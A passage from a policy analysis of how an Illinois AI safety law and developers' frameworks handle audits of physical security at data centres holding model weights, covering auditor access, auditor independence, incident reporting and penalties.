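The law gives auditors access to all "materials" they reasonably need, but no explicit right to enter a data hall, least of all one that belongs to a cloud firm or a landlord. The carve-out problem could therefore reappear in AI audits, because the developer's auditor might accept a SOC 2 report from the cloud firm that leaves out the operator's physical security, such as its fence.

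The law's rules on independence are better than those of an ordinary commercial audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result, although the developer still chooses the auditor. The auditor must describe material departures from the rules, and the developer must publish the report within 30 days. The developer may redact details that would endanger its security, so the public will probably learn little about any particular site.

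Illinois requires unauthorised access to model weights to be reported within 72 hours only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service that quietly copied a model would not trigger this requirement. A large developer that does not have the required audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

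Developers' own frameworks sometimes mention physical security more clearly than these public rules do. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed it among the expected protections for more dangerous models. It also called for audits that spot-check whether controls work, and for the company to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the same criteria. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also called for outside auditors to check its security controls regularly. These commitments could cover rented data halls, but neither company has published audit results for a named site, so outsiders cannot check whether, for example, a landlord has cancelled old badges.
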